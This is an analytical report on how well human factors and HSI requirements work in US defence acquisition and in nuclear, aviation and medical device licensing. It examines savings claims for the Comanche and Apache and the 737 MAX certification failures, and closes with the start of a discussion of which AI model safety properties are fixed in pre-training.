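### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms left in force

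The Pentagon reorganised its buying in 2025 and 2026 to field weapons faster. For HSI, the most important change was the end of JCIDS (the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System), the process through which the services got approval for what a new weapon had to do. According to a 15 January 2026 entry in DAU's log, a new Joint Forces Requirement Process had replaced it.

HSI had only a modest place in JCIDS. The JCIDS manual, as quoted in a Department of Defense (2023) summary, had no key performance parameter for HSI as a whole. Two domains, survivability and safety, contributed to the parameter for protecting troops. Otherwise HSI came under "other system attributes", where it counted if it had a major effect on the weapon. Losing these provisions is a limited setback, unless the new process includes an equivalent. The Navy set the DD(X)'s crew limit in 1997, before JCIDS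 existed, and a service that wants such a limit can presumably still write one into its requirements.

The specific HSI policies appear to have survived. In May 2026 the Pentagon's HSI web page still cited both the main acquisition directive and instruction 5000.95. These citations are probably current, because the page uses the name "Department of War" and so must have been revised after the department began using that name. DAU's log shows an April 2026 change to the instruction on how the acquisition system operates, but no cancellation of 5000.95. That is weak evidence, because the log never listed 5000.95.

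It is less clear whether the 2008 statute is still in force. DeLuca was still quoting it in 2023, but the web page relies on the directive and the instruction. Repeal would make it easier for the Pentagon to abandon central coordination of HSI, but it would change little for program managers, because the statute never placed a duty on them.

The directive does apply to managers, but it says that HSI planning "will begin in the early stages" of a program, almost the same wording that GAO criticised in 2003. The managers of the LHA(R) could have agreed to it and still waited until preliminary design to start HSI planning.

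## How good the evidence of benefit is

Starting HSI early takes time and money, so a manager can reasonably ask what the program gains. Booher tried to answer in dollars in his 1997 report, which he wrote under an Army contract two years after he left MANPRINT. He compared what three programs spent on human factors with their "cost avoidance", meaning later spending that the Army would not need.

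| Program | Savings | Spending on human factors | Ratio | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.29 billion | $74.9 million | 43.9 to 1 | 20 years |
| Longbow Apache helicopter | $268.8 million | $12.3 million | 21.8 to 1 | 20 years |
| Fox reconnaissance vehicle | $2 million to $4 million | $60,000 | 33 to 1 | 1 year |

The two helicopter figures are forecasts that depend heavily on what the analysts chose to compare and on numbers that nobody could yet check.

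### The Comanche's $3.29 billion

The Comanche estimate comes from a 1995 report by Minninger and two colleagues. They used an Army cost model to compare the Comanche with the OH-58A/C scouts and AH-1 gunships it would replace, assuming that old and new helicopters flew equally often. Manpower made up $2.67 billion of the savings, personnel and training $440 million, and safety, health and survivability $180 million. The manpower saving was 32% of what the Army would have spent on the older helicopters, which implies spending of about $8.3 billion on them and $5.6 billion on the Comanche.

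Almost any new helicopter with a modern engine and electronics would probably have needed fewer mechanics than one from the Vietnam era. The estimate counts the whole difference in these categories as a benefit of MANPRINT, although Booher acknowledged that the analysts could not always separate MANPRINT's share. A fairer comparison would have been with a new helicopter whose designers had left human factors until late, but nobody estimated that helicopter's running costs.

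The $75 million of human factors work could produce $3.29 billion of savings only if the Army also bought the Comanche. GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1995) put the cost of developing and buying 1,292 of them at more than $44 billion. Booher did not claim that the Comanche would pay for itself, and he pointed out that the old helicopters could not do many of its jobs.

A more specific problem is that the analysts based the maintenance figure for the old helicopters on the Army's standard planning factors, but used the program's own target for the Comanche. That target was presumably the requirement of 2.6 hours of maintenance per flight hour that the Army had set in 1987. GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1992) reported a Pentagon estimate that the true burden could be as much as three times higher. In October 1994 the program office and three other Army organisations agreed that 2.6 was unrealistic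 and settled on 3.2. Army analysts thought that even 3.2 carried a medium to high risk and that 4.3 would be safer.

GAO estimated that a higher figure would add about $800 million in support costs. Subtracting that from Booher's total leaves roughly $2.5 billion and a ratio of 33 to 1, although the two estimates may not cover the same fleet or period. Booher published the larger total almost three years after the agreement on 3.2.

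The spending figure is also uncertain. Booher first divided the savings by the $26.9 million that the program planned to spend on MANPRINT from 1997 to 2006, and got 122 to 1. Including the earlier design work lowered the ratio to about 44 to 1. But Booher believed that an ordinary program would have spent nearly as much on the same specialists. If so, the mandate itself added very little cost, and dividing any savings by that small amount would give a huge and fairly meaningless ratio.

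The estimate of 91 deaths avoided uses the same baseline. Safety analysts reviewed nine years of accidents and judged that better design could have prevented 26 deaths in the AH-1 and 39 in the OH-58. Scaling those 65 deaths to 20 years gives 144, so someone must have adjusted the total downwards, but Booher does not explain how. The estimate also holds only if the old helicopters would otherwise have kept flying. By 2004 the Army was already retiring the AH-1 and OH-58A/C from the National Guard because of a study it had done shortly before September 2001. Some of the 91 deaths would therefore have been avoided even without the Comanche.

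### Why the Army cancelled it

Booher wrote of "91 lives saved" with the Comanche helicopter, but this figure doesn't count lives saved in operations, because the Comanche never carried soldiers on one. The Army had spent about $6.9 billion on the helicopter when it announced the cancellation on 23 February 2004, and one of its generals thought that two of them worked.

The Department of Defense's *Briefing on the Restructure and Revitalization of Army Aviation* (2004) gives the reasons for cancelling the Comanche. The Army conceived it in 1983 as a stealthy helicopter that could fly deep into Soviet-held territory. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the danger came more from heat-seeking missiles and anti-aircraft guns. Protecting the Comanche from them would have cost several billion dollars more, and the extra equipment would have made it less stealthy. An upgraded Longbow Apache could do everything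 else the Army wanted from the Comanche.

The other reason was money. The roughly $14 billion budgeted to 2011 would have bought 121 Comanches. The Army planned to use it instead to buy almost 800 other aircraft and to upgrade or rebuild 1,400 more.

None of the officials blamed human factors. Lieutenant General Richard Cody, who had flown the Comanche, praised its fault diagnosis and its simplified maintenance system. The only plausible link is indirect, through the second seat, which GAO said had added weight and cost. But the price per helicopter rose from $12.1 million in 1985 to $34.4 million in 1995, and GAO attributed most of that increase to repeated restructuring and a 74% cut in the number the Army planned to buy.

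The cancellation shows that a 20-year saving should be discounted for the chance that the system never enters service, though not that the human factors work was bad. That chance was not small. The Army also cancelled the Crusader, Booher's fourth case study, in 2002 (Bender, 2004, *US Army terminates Comanche copter*). Booher had no cost figures for the Crusader, which was the later name for the howitzer project in the 1986 sample plan. Analysts had finally used modelling to address that plan's question about crew size. They found that crews of two took 6% longer and made 80% more errors than crews of three, so they recommended three.

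### Two totals for the Apache

Booher gives the Apache's savings as $16.8 million in one place and $268.8 million in another. The smaller figure comes from a 1994 study by the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. The company's MANPRINT team had recorded 161 problems and resolved 86. The company thought it could put a dollar value on 80 of the solutions, but did so for only five. Booher multiplied the total for those five by 16 to cover all 80.

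| Correction | Estimated saving | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fairing that could direct debris into an engine | Over $10 million | About $10,000 |
| Platform for mechanics working on the rotor head | $4.6 million | $568,000 |
| Brackets that stopped seats collapsing safely in a crash | $2.6 million | Under $10,000 |
| Access to a pin in the flight controls | About $300,000 | $8,000 |
| Mounting for a data unit | Over $76,000 | About $4,000 |

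(The savings add up to about $17.6 million, or $17 million after the cost of the changes, so the published total is slightly lower than its parts.)

Multiplying the savings from the five corrections by 16 is reasonable only if those five are typical of all 80. Booher writes that the company chose them to represent a wide range of effects, but a chart in the same report labels them "High Payoff". The fairing correction alone accounts for more than half of their total savings. If the other 75 corrections each saved about $190,000, as two of the five did, all 80 would save around $31 million.

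The individual savings rest on guesses as well. The analysts estimated that mechanics would need to reach the rotor head 92,000 times over the life of the fleet, and assumed that they would wreck an expensive part 2% of the time. At 1%, the saving would halve. The analysts also assumed a fleet of 800, but in 2004 the Army planned to have 501 Longbows. Some of the analysts' other choices were cautious. They valued a mechanic's time at only $7 an hour and left the value of the crew's lives out of the saving on the seats.

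The safest calculation uses only the five corrections. They cost $600,000 to make, and the whole MANPRINT team cost $2.7 million, so $16.8 million in savings is a return of about 5 to 1. The team would still have paid for itself if the savings were half as large. A return of 5 to 1 is much easier to defend than 21.8 to 1. The main doubt is whether other engineers would have caught the faulty fairing anyway.

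### The Fox vehicle

The Fox is an armoured vehicle that detects nuclear, biological and chemical contamination. An upgrade cut its crew from four to three and gave them more to do, and the upgraded vehicle failed its operational test. The program could not afford to redesign it and repeat the full test. For $60,000, the Army Research Laboratory used computer models to combine two workstations into one and check the crew's workload. The models predicted that missions would be 12% shorter, and the program used the results alongside a cheaper test lasting only two or three weeks.

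Booher's ratio of 33 to 1 uses the low end of the savings; the high end would give 67 to 1. This is the most believable of his three estimates, because the program manager saw the savings in the program's own budget within a year. But the saving was on testing, and Booher offers no service records to show that three soldiers could do the job as well as the model predicted. The case is also weak support for starting early, because the specialists arrived after the vehicle had failed.

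### Counting words in program documents

A few success stories cannot show whether programs that pay more attention to people generally do better. Algarín (2016), in *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success*, looked for this relationship in 546 documents from 16 major programs, including the F-35 fighter and the V-22 Osprey. The Army's HSI office provided most of the research support.

Algarín measured attention to HSI by the percentage of words in each document that came from three lists. The list for manpower, personnel and training included "maintainer" and "manpower", but also "manager", "management" and "operational". The human factors list included "performance", and the safety list included "security". Such general words are common in any document about a weapons program, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much HSI work anyone did.

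The next step was logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a program breaching its schedule. Algarín's equation for that outcome was:

log-odds of a schedule breach = 0.06 − 0.74 × (percentage of manpower, personnel and training words)

The equation gives a 34% chance of a breach if these words make up 1% of a document, and a 19% chance if they make up 2%. In a 2,000-word document, that difference is 20 words, which an author could add by writing "manager" 20 more times.

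Algarín tested six outcomes and counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.10, twice the usual threshold of 0.05. Four of the six models met this threshold, but by the usual rough measure they explained only 6% to 14% of the variation. Algarín acknowledged that they had little predictive power. Their predictions were barely better than ignoring the words and always guessing the more common outcome.

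| Outcome | Model correct | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule breach | 71% | 71% |
| Program over budget | 70% | 68% |
| Cost per unit increased | 80% | 79% |
| Annual spending above the request | 77% | 74% |

Some of the coefficients count against HSI. More manpower, personnel and training words were associated with a lower chance of three of the problems, but a higher chance of spending more than the program had requested for the year. More safety words were also associated with overspending. Neither association with overspending is significant at the 0.05 threshold, and the three results that remain significant all favour HSI.

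Algarín treated 546 documents from 16 programs as separate cases. But documents from the same program share much of the same history, and 71 of the 546 were about the F-22 fighter. Counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Scoring ten software programs

Ratanaphruks (2026), in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, used judgement rather than word counts to score ten military software programs on five equally weighted dimensions. Four cover how the military bought the software and how the company built it: the purchasing route, the contract, the type of contractor, and signs that developers worked in short cycles with users. The fifth covers results, such as test findings, adoption and user complaints.

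Three programs scored highest: TITAN (a ground station for intelligence and targeting), the Army's augmented-reality headset program, and KRADOS (which the Air Force uses to plan air operations). All three used newer, more flexible purchasing methods. Across the ten programs, those with higher scores on the first four dimensions tended to have better results.

Those four dimensions mostly measure conditions that should make human factors work easier. A program could score well on them without employing any human factors specialists. The exception, the Army's artillery software AFATDS, is therefore the most relevant case for a mandate. It had more traditional contractors, but it also had MANPRINT's help and regular sessions with soldiers during development, and it scored well on results. This is encouraging for MANPRINT, though it is only one program.

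Ratanaphruks acknowledges most of the limits. She used only public sources, and older programs have had more time to accumulate published complaints. The scores also depend on when she assigned them, and she thought the headset would probably have scored lower on results before the company Anduril took over. She seems to have done all the scoring herself, so nobody knows whether a second person would have ranked the programs similarly. With only ten programs, scoring two or three of them differently could remove the pattern.

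### The F119 engine

The Air Force's F119 engine, which Pratt & Whitney developed for the F-22 fighter, is a useful additional case because it entered service and had no connection to MANPRINT. *The F119 Engine* (Liu, Valerdi and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs its development from published histories and interviews with the company's engineers.

The Air Force had struggled with the unreliable F100, Pratt & Whitney's previous fighter engine, and made ease of maintenance a priority from the start. Pratt & Whitney had recently lost most of the engine business for another fighter, the F-16, to General Electric. It sent engineers to Air Force bases, where mechanics showed them badly designed tools and supposedly one-person jobs that needed two people.

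The chief engineer, Frank Gillette, turned these lessons into checkable rules. Mechanics should be able to service the whole engine with five hand tools. They had to be able to remove each replaceable part within 20 minutes, with one tool and without taking off another part first. Every drawing had to list the tools needed to service the part. The company also built several full-scale mock-ups, which cost over $2 million each when an engine cost about $7 million, and made its engineers try the jobs by hand. If a part failed, the team responsible had to redesign it.

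Maintaining the finished F119, Pratt & Whitney's engine, took six tools. Pietryga (2018), in *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a presentation from the Air Force's research laboratory, gives about 150 for a version of the F100. The Air Force chose the F119 in 1991, although General Electric's rival engine flew faster in tests and met the maintenance requirements. Ease of maintenance was an important reason, but Pratt & Whitney had also run about 50% more hours of tests, and its design was less technically risky.

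This case is good evidence that a customer can get an engine that is easier to maintain by asking for one early and making companies compete over it, but it is poor evidence about savings. Liu and colleagues chose the engine because it was a success, the Air Force's HSI office helped fund the research, and two of the five authors had worked there. The much-quoted 75% reduction in routine maintenance items was a design goal. The researchers had also hoped to find out what the HSI work cost, but the records were missing, and the engineers said they could no longer separate it from the rest of the engineering. If good HSI work can't be separated from ordinary engineering, precise ratios of savings to cost deserve some suspicion.

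The Air Force did not set up its HSI office until 2007, so the label was also applied retrospectively. Pratt & Whitney had no single HSI group and spread the work across its existing engineering teams. It did have a demanding customer, a chief engineer who enforced the rules, and a strong fear of losing again.

### What would settle the question

There is good evidence that human factors specialists changed designs. The Apache's fairing, the F119's tools and the Comanche's second seat are specific changes made for known reasons. The evidence that programs did better as a result is much weaker. It comes from forecasts, weak correlations and comparisons such as GAO's review of four unfinished Navy ships. The evidence that a mandate produces better programs is weaker still, since the F119 did well without one.

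The military has known about this gap for a long time. In *The Contribution of Human Factors in Military System Development*, Price, Fiorello and colleagues (1980) proposed a way to measure how human factors work affects a system's capability, cost and compatibility with users. They thought the method was feasible but needed to be validated on real cases. Their chart comparing programs with and without good human factors work was hypothetical. A later workshop at the National Academies concluded that only a few projects allow a fairly quantitative comparison of costs and benefits, and that avoided costs are among the easier benefits to argue for. That may be why estimates like Booher's are so common.

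The most convincing test would be a randomised trial, which would have to use small programs because there are too few large ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that systems exceed their maintenance targets by 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and that early help from specialists would cut the average to 10%. A common rule of thumb for the number of programs needed in each group is 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)². That gives 16 × (40 ÷ 20)² = 64 programs per group, or 128 in all. Algarín's sample of 16 programs and GAO's sample of four ships are far too small.

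The Army buys many small systems and has never had enough specialists to assess them all, so it could allocate their early help by lottery without depriving anyone of help they were otherwise sure to get. It would need to record the targets for crew size, training time and maintenance before the lottery, then measure all three after several years in service. Results would take perhaps a decade.

A cheaper study could start now and compare old forecasts with service records. By early 2025 the Air Force had more than 400 F119 engines with over 900,000 flight hours, according to American Machinist's *P&W Wins $1.5B USAF Engine Sustainment Contract* (2025). Researchers could compare the maintenance those engines needed with the designers' targets and with the F100's record at the same age. They could do the same for the Longbow Apache, but they would need to check how the Army counted maintenance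 hours. GAO's *Longbow Apache Helicopter* (1991) found that the Army's method had understated the work the original Apache needed, which left its maintenance units short of people. The Army planned to count the Longbow's hours the same way.

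## Human factors as a condition of a licence

The Army's personnel chief could object to a weapon but could not stop it. The American regulators of nuclear plants, airliners and medical devices can stop a product, because a company may not operate or sell it without their approval. They also don't pay for the product and have no delivery date to meet. All three now use their power of approval to require human factors work, but they become involved at different stages.

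### Three Mile Island and the old control rooms

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed whether the valve had power to open, not whether it was open. When the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed. They took another instrument's reading to mean that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

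The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a human factors firm, Essex Corporation, evaluate the control room and the operators' performance. The firm's team published its work as *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980). A separate NRC analysis (1979) identified several human factors as direct causes of the accident and quoted Essex's verdict that "nuclear power plant procedures have not progressed out of the stone age". The industry had some warning. According to EPRI, the industry's research institute, an earlier review of working control rooms had found many design problems.

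The NRC then required every commercial plant, whether running or under construction, to review its control room for human factors problems. The reviews covered the layout, labels, alarms and lighting, and whether operators had the information they needed. Each plant also had to install a display that brought together the most important safety measurements. Plants could negotiate their schedules, but the NRC did not want other work to delay the display.

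The power to refuse a licence did not guarantee good results. The NRC's *Task I.D*, a record of this follow-up work, reports that staff checked the displays at 57 reactors and found that a large percentage did not meet the requirements. The NRC responded by sending the industry a document on acceptable and unacceptable designs. The companies presumably knew that shutting down dozens of reactors over a display would have been drastic.

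Two proposals the NRC considered in the 1980s show how much more expensive it was to change an old plant. One would have added automatic indicators to existing reactors to show when a safety system was out of action. The other was a control room design standard for plants that did not yet have a licence. The NRC measured the benefit in man-rem, a unit of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed.

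| Proposal | Reactors | Total cost | Dose avoided | Dose avoided per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status indicators in existing plants | 71 | $48.6 million | 12,000 man-rem | About 250 man-rem |
| Design standard for new plants | 15 | $1.39 million | 840 man-rem | About 600 man-rem |

The indicators would have cost $644,500 per plant to install, including $300,000 to deal with the limited number of openings for electrical cables. Redesigning the control room of a plant due between 1987 and 1990 would have cost about $100,000. The staff assumed no extra cost for a plant due after 1990. The ratio is rough because the two proposals covered different improvements and the benefits depend on guesses that operators would make 2% or 3% fewer errors. The NRC adopted neither proposal as a new requirement. It decided that existing reviews and guidelines had already made the design standard unnecessary.

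### How the NRC reviews a new design

For new plants, a rule the NRC wrote after the accident requires applicants to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art" human factors principles before they commit to fabricating the panels. NRC reviewers later called this the key regulation requiring human factors work in the design.

The rule only partly solved the problem of timing. When companies applied for approval of standard reactor designs in the early 1990s, their applications lacked detailed control room designs, so the NRC had little to inspect. Its staff also knew from experience that many human factors problems begin early in design. They decided to review the design process as well as the finished product, but existing regulations and guidance had no criteria for reviewing the process. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 1994) provided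 those criteria.

Under the 2012 edition of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, the applicant first describes its human factors team and program. The team should have the authority to hold up delivery or installation of its products until a defect is resolved. The program should run from the start of design until the plant finishes its first start-up tests.

The review has 12 parts, including lessons from earlier plants, the division of work between people and automation, staffing, controls and training. For most parts, the applicant can first send the NRC an implementation plan that describes its method. Reviewers check that the plan is detailed enough for different engineers to get consistent results. The applicant then does the work and submits a summary of the results.

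If a company submits its method for calculating how many operators its control room needs before doing the calculation, a reviewer can object while only a document has to change. A reviewer who sees only the result and objects to the method has to ask for the whole calculation again, perhaps after the company has ordered the consoles.

Companies don't have to use this option for every part. A company that has already finished the work can describe its method and results together. The NRC can also certify a standard design before the company has finished the human factors work, basing its approval on the implementation plans. It then attaches inspections, tests and acceptance criteria to the certificate to make sure the company completes the work as planned. For some plans, the company needs the NRC's permission to make any change.

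Near the end of the process, crews work through normal operations and accidents in a realistic simulator. They should be licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers, and the people running the test should never have been on the design team. The applicant has to specify the scenarios and the pass or fail measures in advance. The NRC will not accept a promise to work out the details later, though such a promise would have been enough for many early MANPRINT plans.

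NUREG-0711 is guidance, and only laws, regulations, licences and orders bind a company. But an applicant that ignores the guidance must persuade the NRC that its own approach meets the regulations before it can operate the plant.

The procedure has drawbacks, especially for old plants. Utilities told researchers that regulation was a substantial obstacle to modernising their plants and that they lacked human factors experience, according to Mortenson (2022). Some caution is sensible. The 2012 guidance warns that operators may carry old habits over to new controls, and that disused instruments left on a panel can distract them. But a utility can avoid much of this scrutiny by keeping its 1970s equipment, even though that may not be the safest choice.

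*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, in March 2026. Some of the requirements can be traced to Three Mile Island. Designers must give operators a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, according to *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR). The NRC must also approve a plant's staffing plan before it grants an operating licence. MANPRINT's supporters never had comparable control over manpower.

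The amount of human factors work depends on the reactor's design. If the reactor relies on operators to limit the effects of an accident, the company must use human factors analysis to support its proposed number and qualifications of operators. The requirements are lighter for a reactor that can limit those effects without operators. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both human factors psychologists at the NRC, recommend that companies define the operators' role early because this choice affects the whole review. Their advice is sound, but the rule also gives a company a reason to claim that its reactor needs little from its operators, so reviewers need to test that claim first.

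### The flight-deck rule and the 737 MAX

Before a manufacturer can deliver a new type of airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design. The manufacturer applies for certification, agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet, and proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets them. It then submits its analyses and the results of inspections and tests.

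In May 2013, the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) added a rule specifically about flight crews' errors, 25.1302, to the design standards for large aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the applicant must show that trained crew members can safely do all the tasks for which they use the equipment, and must examine each piece of equipment separately and in combination with the rest. According to the Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the rule aims to reduce errors caused by the design and to help crews notice and manage the errors they still make.

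The rule did not apply to the Boeing 737 MAX because Boeing had applied for approval before 2013, and the FAA normally judges an aircraft by the rules in force when its manufacturer applies. The MAX was also an amendment to a design from the 1960s, so the review focused mainly on what had changed.

One change was software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, it did so repeatedly because of faulty sensor readings, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The United States grounded the MAX until November 2020.

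Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it with a procedure they already knew. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate manufacturers, examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but only on their response to the aircraft's movement. The tests left out the faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. In the accidents, the crews had to work out what was wrong while several alarms were going off.

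AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume how pilots would respond but gave no clear directions on multiple alerts. Certification could therefore accept an assumption that nobody had tested under the conditions that mattered most. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019) reported that the NTSB made seven recommendations, including that safety assessments consider how pilots will respond to several alerts together.

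The other problem was that the FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. This gives it access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but those engineers depend on the manufacturer for their jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* lists this delegation among the main concerns that inquiries raised after the crashes.

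In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation officials, found that the documents Boeing submitted had never treated MCAS as one complete function. The relevant information was spread across many documents, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's tests were adequate. The Army had a similar problem before MANPRINT, when staff officers did not automatically receive the laboratory reports they needed. The panel recommended more human factors staff at the FAA and more attention to human factors throughout certification.

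### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Section 119(b) bars the FAA from issuing a new certificate, or an amended one like the MAX's, unless the applicant has shown that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions (FAA, 2021). Congress also required an education program on how modern flight decks affect human performance.

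The act also limits what the FAA can delegate. The agency must review and validate the human factors assumptions for a critical design feature before it lets a manufacturer's employees make the safety findings. This is probably the most useful change for human factors specialists, because it gives the FAA a reason to examine those assumptions before the company has built a large safety analysis on them.

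Implementation of the law has been slow and inconsistent. In August 2024, more than three and a half years after the law passed, the FAA issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised the criteria manufacturers use to assess systems such as flight controls. Certification files are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the FAA applies the requirement for realistic response times.

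Congress relaxed one provision when it became expensive. The provision barred the FAA, from December 2022, from certifying an airliner unless its alerting system helped the crew decide which problem to deal with first. Two versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still waiting for certification as the deadline approached. Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied before the law passed, and in exchange required other safety improvements on the MAX. There was a reasonable case for the exemption, since pilots who switch between versions of the 737 may be safer with similar cockpits, although that similarity was itself a result of earlier design decisions.

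By August 2026 Congress was also considering a bipartisan bill to speed up approval of electric air taxis (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). The bill does not target the human factors rules, and faster decisions might even help if they led the FAA to raise its questions earlier.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates how companies design medical devices and, for many devices, whether they can sell them. In 1997 it added "design controls" to its manufacturing rules. Companies had to write down what users needed, turn those needs into requirements, and review the design at planned stages. Each review had to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage being reviewed. Companies also had to test the device in actual or simulated use. A new quality rule replaced these controls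 in February 2026 but kept the same basic sequence.

The FDA checks this process mainly through inspections, so it may not discover that a company skipped a step until after the device is on sale. It can also review human factors when it decides whether to approve the device. For this review, the company identifies critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, and has representative users perform them without help. If someone makes a mistake, the company has to find out why and decide whether to change the device.

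In 2016, FDA guidance recommended testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients. If 10% of users would make a particular error, the chance of seeing it at least once among 15 people is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For an error that 1% would make, the chance is 14%. A 1% error still matters on a pump that a hospital uses thousands of times a year. The test is good at finding common errors, but the company has to find the rare ones through analysis and earlier studies.

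For years, companies were unsure when they had to submit such tests. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) reports that this was a particular problem for devices using the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA published final guidance in May 2026. *Final human factors submissions guidance offers revamped documentation system* (DiAngelo) describes how a company now uses a risk-based flowchart to choose among three categories of submission. The highest-risk category requires the most evidence.

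The FDA also added a human factors validation section to its electronic submission forms from 1 August 2026, according to Exponent's *Updated eSTAR templates will include a human factors validation section* (2026). The change is small, but a blank section is hard for a company or a reviewer to overlook. If the evidence is inadequate, the FDA can put the application on hold and ask for more. The company then loses months of sales and may have to repeat the test or redesign the device.

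The FDA's guidance does not by itself ensure that companies start human factors work early. A company can ask the FDA to comment on its test plan before testing, but it can also wait and submit the finished results. By then, changing the shape of an injector may require new moulds and new tests of the dose it delivers, so the company will be tempted to add a warning to the instructions instead.

Evidence that these requirements reduced use errors or recalls is weak. The FDA studied recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 and attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind them to design faults that adequate design controls might have prevented. This shows there was a problem to solve, but it doesn't measure how much the controls helped. The figure also covers all design faults, not just those that caused users to make mistakes.

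Counting recalls before and after 1997 would not settle the matter, because the number of devices in use, their software and the way hospitals report accidents have all changed. A regulator that looks harder for use errors may also record more of them. A better study would compare the rate of harmful errors per use in similar devices with and without human factors validation. Companies were unsure for years whether to submit tests, which may have left enough variation for such a comparison.

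### Comparing the three regulators

The NRC has the strongest process on paper, mainly because it can comment on a method before the company uses it.

| | NRC | FAA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest likely review | Method plans, before the work | Certification plan, after the company applies | Optional advice on a test plan; otherwise the finished results |
| Independence | Validation team took no part in the design | Manufacturer's employees make some findings for the FAA | Company tests its own device |
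| Specialist reviewers | Human factors staff | Human factors staff, whom the 2019 panel thought too few | Human factors team |
| Main criterion | Pass or fail measures for each simulator scenario | Crew can do its tasks safely; realistic response times | Remaining risk from errors is acceptable |
| Cost of refusal | Plant cannot operate | Airliner cannot enter service | Device cannot go on sale |

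None of the three measures the quality of human factors work with a single number, and it would be hard to devise one that suited both a reactor and an insulin pump. The NRC's approach is a sensible compromise, because the applicant proposes specific measures and cannot change them after seeing the results. But the measures are only as demanding as the test scenarios. If an applicant left the worst combination of alarms out of its simulator, the crew could pass every test and the control room could still have the same weakness as the MAX.

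A buyer can reward a company for exceeding a standard, whereas a company usually gains nothing for doing so under a licence. The Army, for example, gave a helicopter credit in its bid scoring for being easier to maintain than its rival. A buyer also cares about costs that have little to do with safety. The NRC has no reason to object if a reactor needs six mechanics instead of four, as long as it is safe with six.

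Licensing has the advantage of covering every company that wants to enter the market, including those whose customers would never ask for human factors work. A regulator also loses less by refusing a licence than a buyer loses by rejecting a product. When the Army rejected a weapon it had paid to develop, it lost both the money and the weapon.

### When the veto comes at the end

A veto at the end of development can affect early design if the company expects the regulator to use it, even if the regulator never reviews the drawings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a confusing control costs $2 million to correct on paper and $200 million to correct after the final tests. A company that knows about the problem should fix it early if it thinks the chance of refusal is more than 1% (2 ÷ 200).

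The threat of refusing a licence works only if the company knows about the problem and believes the regulator will notice and object. Neither condition held for the 737 MAX. Boeing had not tested how pilots responded with the other alerts sounding, the FAA's guidance did not clearly require it to, and both assumed there was no problem.

Even the NRC's staged review leaves the most realistic evidence until late. Mortenson and Boring's *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation* says designers currently do validation at the end, and proposes repeated testing during design instead. A late test is necessary because only a complete control room shows how its parts work together. But if it is the first test with real operators, the company will be under pressure to correct any problem by changing training or procedures, as Army programs often did.

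The regulator will feel some of that pressure too. The NRC dealt with inadequate safety displays by issuing advice, and Congress relaxed the alerting deadline when two nearly finished aircraft were about to miss it. In July 2026 the NRC proposed new limits on its own power to demand changes once construction of an approved reactor design is under way. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, carries out a presidential order calling for "stringent thresholds" for such changes. The limits would protect companies from expensive reversals by the NRC, but they would also make it harder for the NRC to correct a human factors problem that its reviewers had missed when they reviewed the design on paper.

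## Which safety properties of an AI model are fixed early

Human factors work has to start early in a weapons program because moving a part costs far more once the fleet is built than when the part is still a drawing. An AI model has no tooling or fleet to modify, so a developer that has kept the weights private can correct the model once and give every customer the new version the same day. On this view, the case for mandating early safety work is weaker in AI than it was in defence.

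Pre-training complicates late fixes because it has typically used most of the computing power that goes into a model, and nobody can repeat it in a week. How well a late fix works therefore depends on how much of the problem comes from pre-training.

### Hazardous knowledge in the training data

The clearest evidence of lock-in concerns a model's knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared an early and a late way of keeping a model free of biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

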